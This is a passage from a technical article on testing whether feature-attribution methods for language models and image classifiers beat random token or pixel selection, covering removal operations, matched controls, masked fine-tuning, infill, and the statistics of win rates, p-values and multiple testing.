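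Suppose that removal instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature. The score then changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the feature's value was, so the best order depends only on the weights. Because the noise raises every feature on average, the score falls fastest when the features with the lowest weights are removed first. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that plain gradients, which equal the weights, are optimal here, but the gradient ranking would have to be reversed. Either way, the best order depends on how features are removed, even in a model without interactions.

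The random curve also depends on how tokens are removed, because changing what replaces them changes the curve's endpoint. A random curve made with mask tokens therefore can't serve as the chance baseline for a test that deletes tokens.

No operation tested in *Back to the Baseline* both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. The paper measures removal by how much the classifier's raw scores shrink, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the classifier's internal representation. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data. Even when a replacement filled the whole image, the classifier usually still predicted a class confidently.

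Insertion tests start from an image unlike the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from inputs far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from inputs close to it. Insertion rankings were more stable on this classifier, but the paper attributes this to the unusual starting point they shared, because methods scored well when they quickly moved the classifier away from it. Rankings by symmetric relevance gain, the lowest-first minus highest-first measure that Lan and colleagues use, also changed with the replacement.

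### The same number of tokens

Matching the count is easy for an ordinary deletion curve, where one condition removes $k$ tokens by rank and the other removes $k$ tokens at random. The match can still fail if one condition counts words and the other counts tokens, because five long words may contain ten tokens.

Soft metrics break the match in a less obvious way. They treat each attribution score $s_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. To compute Soft-NS, a measure of sufficiency, a program keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and zeroes it otherwise. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved. If $\Delta$ is that distance and $\Delta_0$ is the distance after zeroing every embedding, then

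$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta)}{\Delta_0}.$$

A high value means the kept tokens largely preserve the prediction. Soft-NC, the counterpart for comprehensiveness, keeps each token with probability $1 - s_i$, and its value is $\Delta/\Delta_0$. A high Soft-NC means losing the high-scored tokens changed the prediction a lot.

For Soft-NS, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives high scores to many tokens keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

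| Source of the scores | Expected words kept | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Input times gradient | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat six of the seven attribution methods. The random scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they kept about half of each review, while most of the attribution methods kept around an eighth.

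The paper's corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, give every method the same expected count. They raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7 tokens, and the ranking stays the same. The paper repeats the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

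After the correction, random scores ranked last on π-Soft-NS for both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On one model, random scores averaged 0.427 over five datasets, while the averages for the eight attribution methods ranged from 0.459 to 0.505. On the other, random scores averaged 0.365, and the attribution methods ranged from 0.419 to 0.467.

On π-Soft-NC, however, random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model, and on the other they beat two and tied with a third. With Llama-3.1-70B, they beat three of seven. So the unequal counts explain why random scores did so well on sufficiency, but several methods still failed to beat chance on comprehensiveness once the counts were equal.

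Most methods scored higher than random selection only at targets above 0.5. The paper does not establish whether the model needs that much context to do the task at all or whether the methods rank their top tokens in the wrong order.

Matching the count still leaves the input damaged, because every sample contains some intact embeddings and some zeroed ones. The paper acknowledges that such inputs may differ from natural text, although supporters of soft metrics hoped that random sampling would keep them closer to it. The corrected metrics also depend on how a method spreads its scores, not just on how it ranks the tokens, so they measure something slightly different from a deletion curve.

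### The same pattern

Removing the same number of features in the same way can still lower a model's score by different amounts. In Wang and Wang (2022), *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masking random pixels in photographs lowered a classifier's score faster, early in the test, than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions, so its top pixels form solid patches. The methods that did best in the test, such as plain gradients, picked isolated pixels, much as random selection does.

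Wang and Wang repeated the random masking within Grad-CAM's top $N$ pixels to separate the effect of scatter from that of importance. They set $N$ between 15,000 and 30,000, out of about 50,000 pixels in the image, and masked $n$ of the $N$ at random. On average, a fraction $n/N$ of the masked pixels were also in Grad-CAM's top $n$. This masking lowered the score faster than masking in Grad-CAM's order or masking at random over the whole image. Its advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half the region was masked.

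Random masking inside the region and random masking over the whole image are both scattered, so the difference between them suggests that Grad-CAM had found pixels that mattered. Random masking inside the region and masking in Grad-CAM's order cover about the same area, so the difference between those two suggests that scatter itself does damage. The plain random control had made an informative method look worse than chance. Wang and Wang caution that the separation is only approximate, because changing the area, the scatter or the number of pixels affects the other two.

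A 100-token passage contains 96 runs of five consecutive tokens. Removing one block of ten tokens from the middle breaks 14 of them, while removing ten random tokens breaks about 40 on average. If a model relies on intact phrases, removing random tokens will do more damage than removing a whole phrase picked out by the method, so comparing the two will understate how good the method is. A fairer control could keep the spacing of the method's tokens and shift the whole set to a random place in the passage.

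Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results confirm that the choice of tokens affects how much removing them damages the text, though they don't show that scatter is the reason. At the same removal levels, 19.9% of sentences were improbable when they cut out the tokens chosen by gradient norm, and 81.4% when they cut out those chosen by KernelSHAP. In their infill test, KernelSHAP was barely better than random selection on these sentences. If removing random tokens does as much damage as removing the ones KernelSHAP chooses, subtracting a random curve from the gradient norm's curve takes away too much.

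### The same eligible tokens

Some tokens in a chat prompt carry no evidence but mark the prompt's structure. One marks the start of the text, and others mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Removing such a token can ruin the output regardless of the passage's content. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the Llama prompts had to end with the header that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model might not answer in the required format.

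Suppose that 20 of a prompt's 200 tokens belong to the template. If the control removes 20 tokens at random from the whole prompt, it removes at least one template token in about 89% of draws. A method that scores only the passage never removes any, so its curve may lie above the random curve only because the control broke the format. The opposite error can occur if a method ranks template tokens highly and gets credit for the collapse that follows their removal.

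The solution is to set the list of removable tokens before ranking or randomly drawing any. *Tracing the Evidence* excludes template tokens. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a model's uncertainty about medical exam questions to the tokens of the question. Its list includes only question and answer-option tokens that contain a letter or digit, which rules out bare punctuation. It zeroes the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens and, for comparison, those of an equal number of random tokens from the same list.

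Drawing from a shared list may not be enough if the list mixes different kinds of input. One of the tests in *Tracing the Evidence* ranks image and question tokens together, then blurs the selected image regions and replaces the selected question tokens with padding. An image usually supplies far more tokens than a question does, so uniform draws from the joint list would mostly blur the image. A method that selects question words would then be compared with a control that damages the input in a different way. Drawing as many tokens from each part as the method selected there would avoid this.

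### Training the model to expect gaps

One remedy is to train on damaged inputs. An early version, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the features that an attribution method ranks highest from the training data and trains a new model on what is left. This requires training a new model for every attribution method. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the correct class, and the new model may learn to use it.

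Madsen and colleagues instead train a single model to handle any set of masked tokens. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in each text of the other half. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on intact texts. On fully masked texts, the models now did about as well as always guessing the most common class. A statistical test on the models' internal activations showed hardly any sign that the masked texts were unfamiliar, whichever attribution method was used to choose the masked tokens.

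The test masks 10% of the tokens at a time and recalculates the attribution scores after each step. If a passage names France twice, the new scores can therefore show that the second mention has become decisive once the first is masked. The test counts a method as faithful only if the model performs worse than it does with random masking.

On the two datasets that Madsen and colleagues feature, all nine attribution methods beat random selection. Leave-one-out, which masks each token in turn and records the change, scored 51.6 and 40.2, measured as the area between its curve and the random curve. The size of the gradient scored 12.2 and 28.5. But this version of leave-one-out separates tokens that support the answer from tokens that count against it, and removing only the supporting ones can push the model towards the wrong answer. When Madsen and colleagues ignored the sign, leave-one-out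 scored 16.6 and 28.5, hardly more than the gradient.

Masked fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and RoBERTa-large sometimes failed to converge on a synthetic dataset. More importantly, the result describes the fine-tuned model. This isn't a drawback for someone who plans to deploy that model, but the result is little evidence about an existing chat model. Madsen and colleagues tested only fill-in-the-blank models and expect masking support to be harder to add to models that write text from left to right.

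Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also fine-tune on random masks, but use the result only as a stand-in for the original model. Their fine-tuning removes at most a share $\beta$ of each input, and their test stays within the same limit. If a method selects $s$ of an input's $n$ features, the test removes a random fraction of those $s$, namely

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right).$$

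With 200 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$, the test removes at most 20 tokens. For a selection of 50 tokens and $\alpha = 0.5$, it would otherwise remove 25, so the limit lowers the fraction removed to 0.4. Removing a random part of the selection also scatters the gaps, as Wang and Wang's masking inside the Grad-CAM region did.

Zheng and colleagues checked the metric by degrading working attribution methods step by step with random changes, so that they knew the correct ranking in advance. *F-Fidelity* recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did. The ordinary test, which does not fine-tune the model, sometimes rated completely random scores above scores that matched the known evidence. However, the fine-tuned model may rely on different tokens from the original model.

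### Filling the gaps with plausible text

The other remedy repairs the text instead of changing the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train a second language model, the editor, to fill masked gaps so that the text fits a given label. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to support the tested model's second most likely label. If the prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A good attribution method should need fewer masked tokens to flip the prediction.

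With the fine-tuned Gemma and the Pythia-1.4B editor, an average of 33.5% of a film-review sentence had to be masked when tokens were chosen by gradient norm, and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. With the instruction-tuned Gemma, the best method needed 40.8% and random selection 44.8%. For that model, no method consistently beat random selection on news articles. Failed attempts count as 50%, the masking limit, so averages in the mid-forties mean the editor usually failed or came close to the limit. The limit also compresses the differences between methods.

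The procedure measures how easily an editor can reverse the prediction by filling certain gaps. This is not quite a measure of whether the model used the original words there. An editor given a few gaps anywhere in a sentence may be able to reverse the prediction by inserting "not". A random control with the same number of gaps partly accounts for this, if its gaps are equally useful to the editor. The method also needs a capable editor, is slow on long texts and has only been tried on classification. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh add that the editor may learn to exploit shortcuts in the tested model.

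Infill that simply restores the most plausible content can also give a faithful attribution a poor score. *Back to the Baseline* gives the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the attribution leads the test to remove the snow, an image generator will use the rest of the scene to fill it back in. The prediction then stays the same, so the snow appears not to matter.

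In text, the same effect could inflate the gap over random selection. Random selection often removes words such as "the" and "of", which an infill model can restore almost perfectly, so the removal would do little harm. A method that picks names and numbers would remove words that the infill model can't predict, so it would beat the random control whether or not the model being explained had used those words.

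### Choosing the operation by its distance from random

Cohen and colleagues propose judging a removal operation by how well it separates real attribution methods from random selection. Their own operation uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the top-ranked 10 to 50% of a photograph as the classifier's second-ranked class. The attribution method's score rises if the prediction changes to that class.

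To compare operations, they compute an area $A(E)$ for each attribution method $E$, rescale the areas so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and calculate

$$\text{distance} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{E} A(E) - A(\text{random})\right|.$$

On three convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier, repainting scored 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69, while deleting pixels scored 0.26, 0.18 and 0.32. On a vision transformer, repainting did about as well as blurring.

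The reasoning is that viable methods should beat random selection, so an operation that doesn't separate the two must be flawed. That may well be true of a particular operation, but the argument assumes the methods are viable, which is what the random baseline is supposed to test. If researchers choose the operation that puts their methods furthest from random and then report the distance as evidence for those methods, they have partly assumed their conclusion.

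Because the formula takes an absolute value, an operation under which every method did much worse than random would also score well. The rescaling also hides the size of the differences. If random selection has an area of 0.490 and three methods have 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, rescaling all four gives a distance of 0.92, even though the raw gaps may be only noise.

The repainting test may also penalise random selection for reasons unrelated to the classifier. When a prediction flips, Cohen and colleagues weight the success by how much the method's map for the repainted image overlaps with the repainted area and with the method's original map for the new class. A consistent method can overlap heavily with these, but random maps drawn afresh each time overlap by only about 19% when the test uses the top 10% of the image. Without this weighting, the attribution methods were harder to tell apart.

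How scattered the deletions are can also affect the results. Stable Diffusion works poorly on isolated pixels, so Cohen and colleagues repaint whole patches, but a solid region still gives the generator more room to paint a new animal than patches spread across the image do. SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, ranked first on the convolutional networks under other operations, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suspect that scattered deletions do extra damage, which fits Wang and Wang's results. But repainting could be biased towards clustered maps, and testing this would require a random control with the same degree of clustering as the maps.

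They also asked 22 people to choose between the maps that the competing metrics ranked first, and most preferred the repainting metric's choice. This is evidence that the map is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to the model. *F-Fidelity* uses a less circular check, which deliberately degrades a method and takes the correct order of the resulting versions from how much noise was added to each. The original method must still carry some information, because adding noise to a useless ranking produces another useless ranking.

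## When a gap over random is more than luck

Even with a well-matched control, two random orderings of the same prompt usually give different curves. In the additive four-token example, where A adds 3 to the score and B adds 1, the area under the deletion curve averages 10 across random orderings, with a standard deviation of 3.2. The order B, A, C, D beats that average with an area of 7, but a single random ordering does at least as well one time in three. A researcher who drew only one random ordering could therefore easily conclude that the ranking was worthless.

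### Noise from the draw and noise from the texts

The choice of prompts also adds noise. A method may easily beat random selection on some prompts and lose to it on others, so a different sample of prompts would give a different average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) separates two similar sources of variation in benchmark scores, differences in difficulty between questions and differences among a model's answers to the same question. The same calculation works here, with prompts in place of questions and random orderings in place of repeated answers.

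Let $\gamma_i$ be the method's true gap on text $i$, measured against the mean of all possible random orderings, and let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance among those orderings. If a researcher averages $M$ random orderings on each of $N$ texts, the standard error of the mean gap is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\gamma) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/M}{N}}.$$

Drawing more random orderings per text reduces the noise from the orderings but not the variation between texts. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, the scores of random orderings of the same text have a standard deviation of 2, and there are 100 texts. The standard error of the mean gap is then 0.22 with one ordering per text, 0.12 with ten and 0.10 with fifty. Getting it below 0.10 requires more texts, however many orderings are drawn.

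An error bar may cover only one of these components. Suppose a researcher runs random deletion over the same 100 texts 50 times, gets 50 averages and computes the standard error of their mean. The result, 0.03, describes how precisely the researcher knows the random baseline for those texts. A standard error computed from the 100 per-text gaps would be larger, at 0.10, because the gaps also vary with the choice of texts. A claim about the method in general needs the second figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises several prominent benchmarks for reporting only the variation between runs on a fixed set of questions.

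Using one random ordering per text does not bias the mean gap, and the errors average out over thousands of texts. But in this example it more than doubles the standard error, and the gap for any single text is almost uninformative. If a researcher compares several methods against the same draw, a draw that happens to score poorly makes all of them look better than they are.

### Comparing on the same texts

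Texts differ greatly in how fast their scores fall, regardless of which tokens are removed first. Suppose random removal lowers the log-probability of the model's output on three texts by 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, while removal in a method's order lowers it by 0.4, 1.3 and 3.1. The method's order causes a larger drop on every text, by 0.2 on average. If the researcher treats the two sets of drops as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.15, and the result looks like noise. Pairing the drops by text gives differences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, with a standard error of only 0.06.

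The second calculation is a paired comparison. Miller shows that pairing helps whenever the two sets of scores rise and fall together, which they should if both come from the same texts. Wang estimates the benefit for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. Pairing lowers the threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

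Texts in a dataset may also be related. Reading-comprehension datasets such as SQuAD ask several questions about each passage, and a method that does well on one question may do well on the others. Treating these questions as independent makes the standard error too small. On DROP, a similar dataset, Miller found that correcting for shared passages raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. In a deletion test, the remedy is to compute the standard error with the passage as the unit.

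Achara and colleagues made a paired comparison in their test on medical exam questions. For each of 100 questions, they took the change in the model's uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, after zeroing the top-ranked token, and subtracted the average change for 20 random tokens from the same question. The mean advantage was 0.038 on one model (95% interval 0.024 to 0.053) and 0.045 on the other (0.030 to 0.062).

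The intervals come from recalculating the mean on 10,000 bootstrap samples, each of 100 questions drawn with replacement from the original 100. Each question's top-token and random results stayed together, so the intervals reflect both the choice of questions and the noise in the 20 random draws. The width of the first interval implies that the advantage had a standard deviation of about 0.07 across questions, nearly twice its mean. So the top token probably fails to beat random tokens on many individual questions, even though it does on average.

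A larger average gap can also be weaker evidence. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies deletion and insertion tests to 30 sales records and checks whether the per-record gaps over random differ from zero. The mean gap was larger for insertion, but the p-value was lower for deletion (below 0.001) than for insertion (below 0.01), because the insertion gap varied much more from record to record.

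### A p-value from random draws

A randomization test measures how unusual a method's result is on one text. Draw $m$ random orderings and count the number $b$ that do at least as well as the method. Under the null hypothesis, the method's ordering is just one more random draw, so it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. The chance that $b$ or fewer random orderings do as well is therefore

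$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The more obvious formula, $b/m$, gives zero when the method beats every draw. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that tests using this formula also reject the null hypothesis too often. With 50 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejects when $b$ is 0, 1 or 2, which happens by chance 3 times in 51, or 5.9%. The excess is small for one test but serious for many. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values will stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests.

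*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out when the formula with the added ones is exact. One condition is that the random orderings must differ from one another and from the original. Most researchers allow repeats, which makes the formula slightly conservative. For a long text the difference is negligible because repeats are very rare.

A very short text has few possible orderings, which limits how small its p-value can be. In the additive four-token example, two of the 24 orderings tie for best, so even a perfect ranking gets $p = 2/24 = 0.083$. Drawing more random orderings cannot lower this to 0.05. But if a method ranked two independent texts of this kind perfectly, the combined probability under the null hypothesis would be $(1/12)^2$, or 0.007.

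The smallest possible p-value is higher if the test uses only the set of top tokens and ignores their order. Keeping one token out of five allows five possible sets, so the smallest p-value is 0.2. Keeping two out of ten allows 45 sets, so the smallest p-value is 0.022.

### The ICE study

Basu and Chakraborty built their ICE study around this kind of test. They tested seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Qwen, Mistral and two versions of Llama. They compared two attribution methods, gradients and attention averaged over all layers and heads, on four English datasets with 500 examples each. SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in AG News it sorts news items by topic.

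For every example, they kept the 20% of tokens that the method ranked highest, removed the others and recorded the score of the model's prediction. They then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. They express the result as normalised score retention,

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x^{r}) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the score on the full text, $s(x^{r})$ the score with only the selected tokens $r$, and $s(\varnothing)$ the score on an empty input. A value of 1 means that the selected tokens preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty input.

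The win rate is the share of the 50 random sets with a lower NSR than the method's set. The effect size is the gap over random divided by the spread of the random sets,

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{NSR}_{\text{method}} - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}},$$

and the p-value is the one above. When the researcher uses a single removal operation, the normalisation has no effect on the win rate, $d$ or $p$ for a text, as long as the full text scores higher than the empty one. It shifts and stretches the method's score and the random scores by the same amounts. It does matter for averages of NSR over texts, where an example whose full and empty scores almost coincide can produce an enormous ratio.

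Basu and Chakraborty illustrate the test with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the full phrase a positive score of 0.78, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty input 0.50. The NSR is therefore $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. If the two words beat 46 of 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as strong faithfulness. But if the other four sets do at least as well as the two words, the p-value is $5/51 = 0.098$, so the result for this text alone would not be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

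Keeping a fixed share of top tokens tests one point on an insertion-type curve, and the result can differ at other points. On German texts with GPT-2, gradients had a win rate of 54.5% and attention had 47.2% when 10% of the tokens were kept. With 50% kept, gradients fell to 42.0% and attention rose to 66.6%.

### Verdicts that depend on the setup

Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaced them with stretches of text from other examples after filtering out words that give away the label. In each case, they treated the random sets the same way as the method's set. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

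| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The largest difference, 44 points, makes a method that looks excellent look worse than chance. Differences this large are rare, and the median for attention across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset was 1.7 points, which could easily be noise.

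Basu and Chakraborty argue that matched random sets cancel the artefacts of unnatural input. The cancellation seems incomplete, because both columns of their table use matched sets and still disagree. This could happen if an operation damages the text to a different degree when applied to the method's tokens than to random ones. Agreement between two operations, as for Qwen on e-SNLI, is better evidence than a high win rate under one.

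Prompt wording had effects of similar size. On SST-2, attention's win rate on GPT-2 ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. On e-SNLI, the gradient win rate ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts, with the model right only about a third of the time, roughly chance for three labels. A confidence interval computed for one prompt does not account for variation from the choice of prompt or removal operation.

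The result can also depend on whether a test removes tokens or whole reasoning steps. In a preliminary extension to written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty tested three models both ways on 50 maths problems. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the score for how much the answer depends on the removed parts was 0.13 with tokens and 0.80 with steps, so the model looked faithful only in the step-level test.

### How far from 50% is far enough

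Under the null hypothesis, a method's win rate on one text is equally likely to be any of 0/50, 1/50 and so on up to 50/50, if there are no ties. With $M$ draws, its variance is $(M+2)/(12M)$, so the mean over $N$ independent texts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{M+2}{12\,M\,N}}.$$

Miller derives the same expression for a benchmark whose questions have probabilities of a correct answer spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 500 texts, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with one draw per text, 1.4 with ten, 1.3 with fifty, and still 1.3 with infinitely many. Taking more than ten draws per text therefore adds little precision to the average win rate.

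A mean win rate of 55% is 3.8 standard errors above chance, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. It is still a weak result, because the method's set beats a random set only slightly more often than another random set would. The same average could also come from a method that beats every random set on a tenth of the texts and ranks tokens arbitrarily on the rest. A histogram of the per-text win rates would distinguish this case from a small advantage spread across all the texts.

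Basu and Chakraborty call a method faithful if its win rate is above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%. These cut-offs are conventions that don't correspond to statistical significance. With 500 texts, a "near-random" 53% is more than two standard errors above chance. With 50 texts, the standard error is 4.2 points, and even 55% could easily be luck.

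Of the 56 configurations tested under deletion (seven models, four datasets and two methods), 18 had win rates below 50%. If every ranking had been arbitrary, about 28 would have fallen below 50% by chance. A better count includes only win rates more than two standard errors from 50%. Twelve of the 18 are that far below, while only one or two would be expected by chance. The other six could be noise. Another 34 configurations are more than two standard errors above 50%.

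Some methods do seem to be worse than random selection on some models. Ten of the twelve cases use gradients, and the lowest rate is 29.5%, for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI. The study's one-sided p-value tests only whether a method is better than random, so a claim that it is worse needs a separate test in the other direction.

Ties could explain part of the shortfall on short texts. The win rate counts only random sets that score strictly lower than the method's set. In a five-token text with one token kept, a random set is the same as the method's set one time in five, and the tie counts as a loss. An arbitrary ranking then has an expected win rate of 40%, not 50%. With ten tokens and two kept, the figure is 48.9%, and the effect disappears for long texts. Five of the twelve low rates come from SST-2, which consists of short sentences. Counting each tie as half a win would restore 50%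 as the chance level.

The averages may include fewer than 500 texts, because all five intervals that Basu and Chakraborty list are wider than 500 independent texts would give. For attention with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate is 86.4%, with a 95% interval from 82.1% to 90.7%, or 4.3 points either way. Per-text win rates lie between 0 and 100%, so they vary most when every text is a complete win or a complete loss. Even then, 500 independent texts would give an interval of only about 3 points either way. The listed intervals would fit roughly 250 to 300 texts better. With 250 texts, the same twelve configurations would still be more than two standard errors below 50%. The intervals also rest on only 200 bootstrap resamples, so each end depends on the five most extreme resamples on that side.

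The effect size $d$ should be compared with its own null distribution. Basu and Chakraborty label it small, medium or large at the customary thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. But $d$ is the method's distance from the mean random score, measured in standard deviations of the random scores, and an arbitrary ranking is typically about one standard deviation away. If the random scores are roughly normal, an arbitrary ranking gets a "large" $d$, positive or negative, on 42% of texts. Its average $d$ over 500 texts would have a standard error of only 0.045, so a "small" average of 0.2 would be clear evidence against chance.

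Win rate and effect size can also rank results differently. Gradients with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI had a win rate of 97.2% and an effect size of 2.50, while attention with Llama 3.2 had a lower win rate (86.4%) but a larger effect size (3.77). This may be because $d$ becomes very large on texts where all the random sets score almost the same, and a few such texts can dominate an average. The win rate has the opposite weakness, since narrow and wide wins count equally.

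### Many tests and too few draws

Anyone who runs enough tests will find some significant results by chance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) ran more than 30 tests on attributions to features inside a model rather than to input tokens. Two reached p < 0.05 before correction. If there were no real effects, 30 tests would produce 1.5 such results on average, so these two are not evidence of a real effect.

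A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive below the chosen level. For the 56 deletion configurations in the ICE study and an overall level of 0.05, a mean win rate must be at least 4.4 points from 50% to pass, given 500 texts and no ties, so a rate of 55% would just pass.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $i$ for which

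$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{\alpha\, i}{m},$$

and reject the $i$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way.

Basu and Chakraborty apply this correction at $\alpha = 0.10$ when they test many texts. With 50 draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/51$, or 0.0196. For 500 texts, the condition then requires $i \geq 500/(0.10 \times 51)$, which means at least 99 texts. The procedure therefore finds either no significant texts or at least 99. In the simplest case, about a fifth of the texts must reach the minimum p-value for any to pass. If a method beat all 50 random sets on 80 texts, about eight times as many as chance predicts, the corrected count could still be zero.

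This may explain why no share of significant texts fell between 0 and 10% in their results for BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once. Among 20 combinations of dataset and attribution method, the share was 0% in 17 and 11.4%, 33.2% and 57.4% in the other three. They used 100 draws there, so after the correction no text counts as significant unless at least 50 of the 500 do. A reported 0% therefore doesn't show that the method failed on every text.

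The number of random draws should depend on the claim being tested. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, give the minimum for one test at significance level $\alpha$ as $1/\alpha - 1$. For $m$ tests, they replace $\alpha$ with $\alpha/m$, because in the worst case only one effect is real and its p-value has to pass the strictest threshold. This minimum only makes a rejection possible. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) recommends $100m$ draws for each of $m$ texts, which estimates a p-value of $1/m$ to within about 10%.

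| Claim | Random draws per text |
|---|---|
| The average win rate over 500 texts is above chance | about 10 |
| The method beats random on one given text, at 0.05 | at least 19 |
| The method beats random on a particular text among 500, at 0.10 after correction | at least 4,999 |
| The same, with reasonably accurate p-values | about 50,000 |

The last row would require 25 million random sets for one model, dataset and method, and a whole deletion curve multiplies that by the number of removal steps. Stopping early can reduce the cost. Fischer and colleagues let the researcher stop after any draw without raising the false-positive rate. In one version, the researcher chooses a number $h$ in advance. Suppose that $L$ of the first $t$ random draws do at least as well as the method. Until $L$ reaches $h$, the p-value is

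$$p_t = \frac{h}{t + h - L}.$$

With $h = 10$ and a threshold of 0.05, the researcher can declare the method better than random after 190 draws if none of them matched it. If ten draws match it first, the test ends without a rejection. This takes about 20 draws when the method's set is no better than the median random set. Basu and Chakraborty mention that early stopping could extend their test to models with 70 billion parameters or more, but they have not tried it.

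Most claims about attribution methods don't require significance tests on individual texts. The claim that a method beats random selection on film reviews is about an average, so 5,000 random sets are far better used as ten draws for each of 500 texts than as 5,000 draws for one text. Per-text p-values are useful when someone wants to rely on the explanation of a particular output, such as a medical answer or a loan refusal.

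### What to report

A usable report includes the number of texts and random draws, how the draws were matched to the method, and how ties were counted. It also gives the mean gap over random on the same texts, with a confidence interval that treats each text as one unit, or each passage when several questions share it. With many texts, the ordinary standard error of the per-text gaps is enough for this interval, and Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary. The report also needs an effect size, the number of configurations tried, and the correction applied for trying that many.

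A report of a 55% win rate might read: "500 texts, 50 random sets each, ties counted as half; mean win rate 55.0%, 95% interval 52.4 to 57.6; mean $d$ 0.15; one of 56 configurations, significant after Bonferroni correction at 0.05." These figures show that the advantage is real but small.

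## How to scale the gap so that models and tasks can be compared

With enough texts, even a small advantage over random selection, such as a 55% win rate, becomes statistically significant. To judge the size of a gap, we need to know the largest gap possible, which depends on the model and the text.

In the redundant four-token case, where either A or B is enough for the full score, random deletion has an average area of 13.33 and the best order has an area of 8, so no method can beat random by more than 5.33. In the joint case, where the score requires both tokens, the areas are 6.67 and 4, so the limit is 2.67. A method that beats random by 2.67 is perfect in the joint case but achieves only half the possible improvement in the redundant one. The effect size $d$ doesn't remove this difference, because it divides the gap by the spread of the random scores rather than by the largest possible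 gap.

### The best attainable ordering

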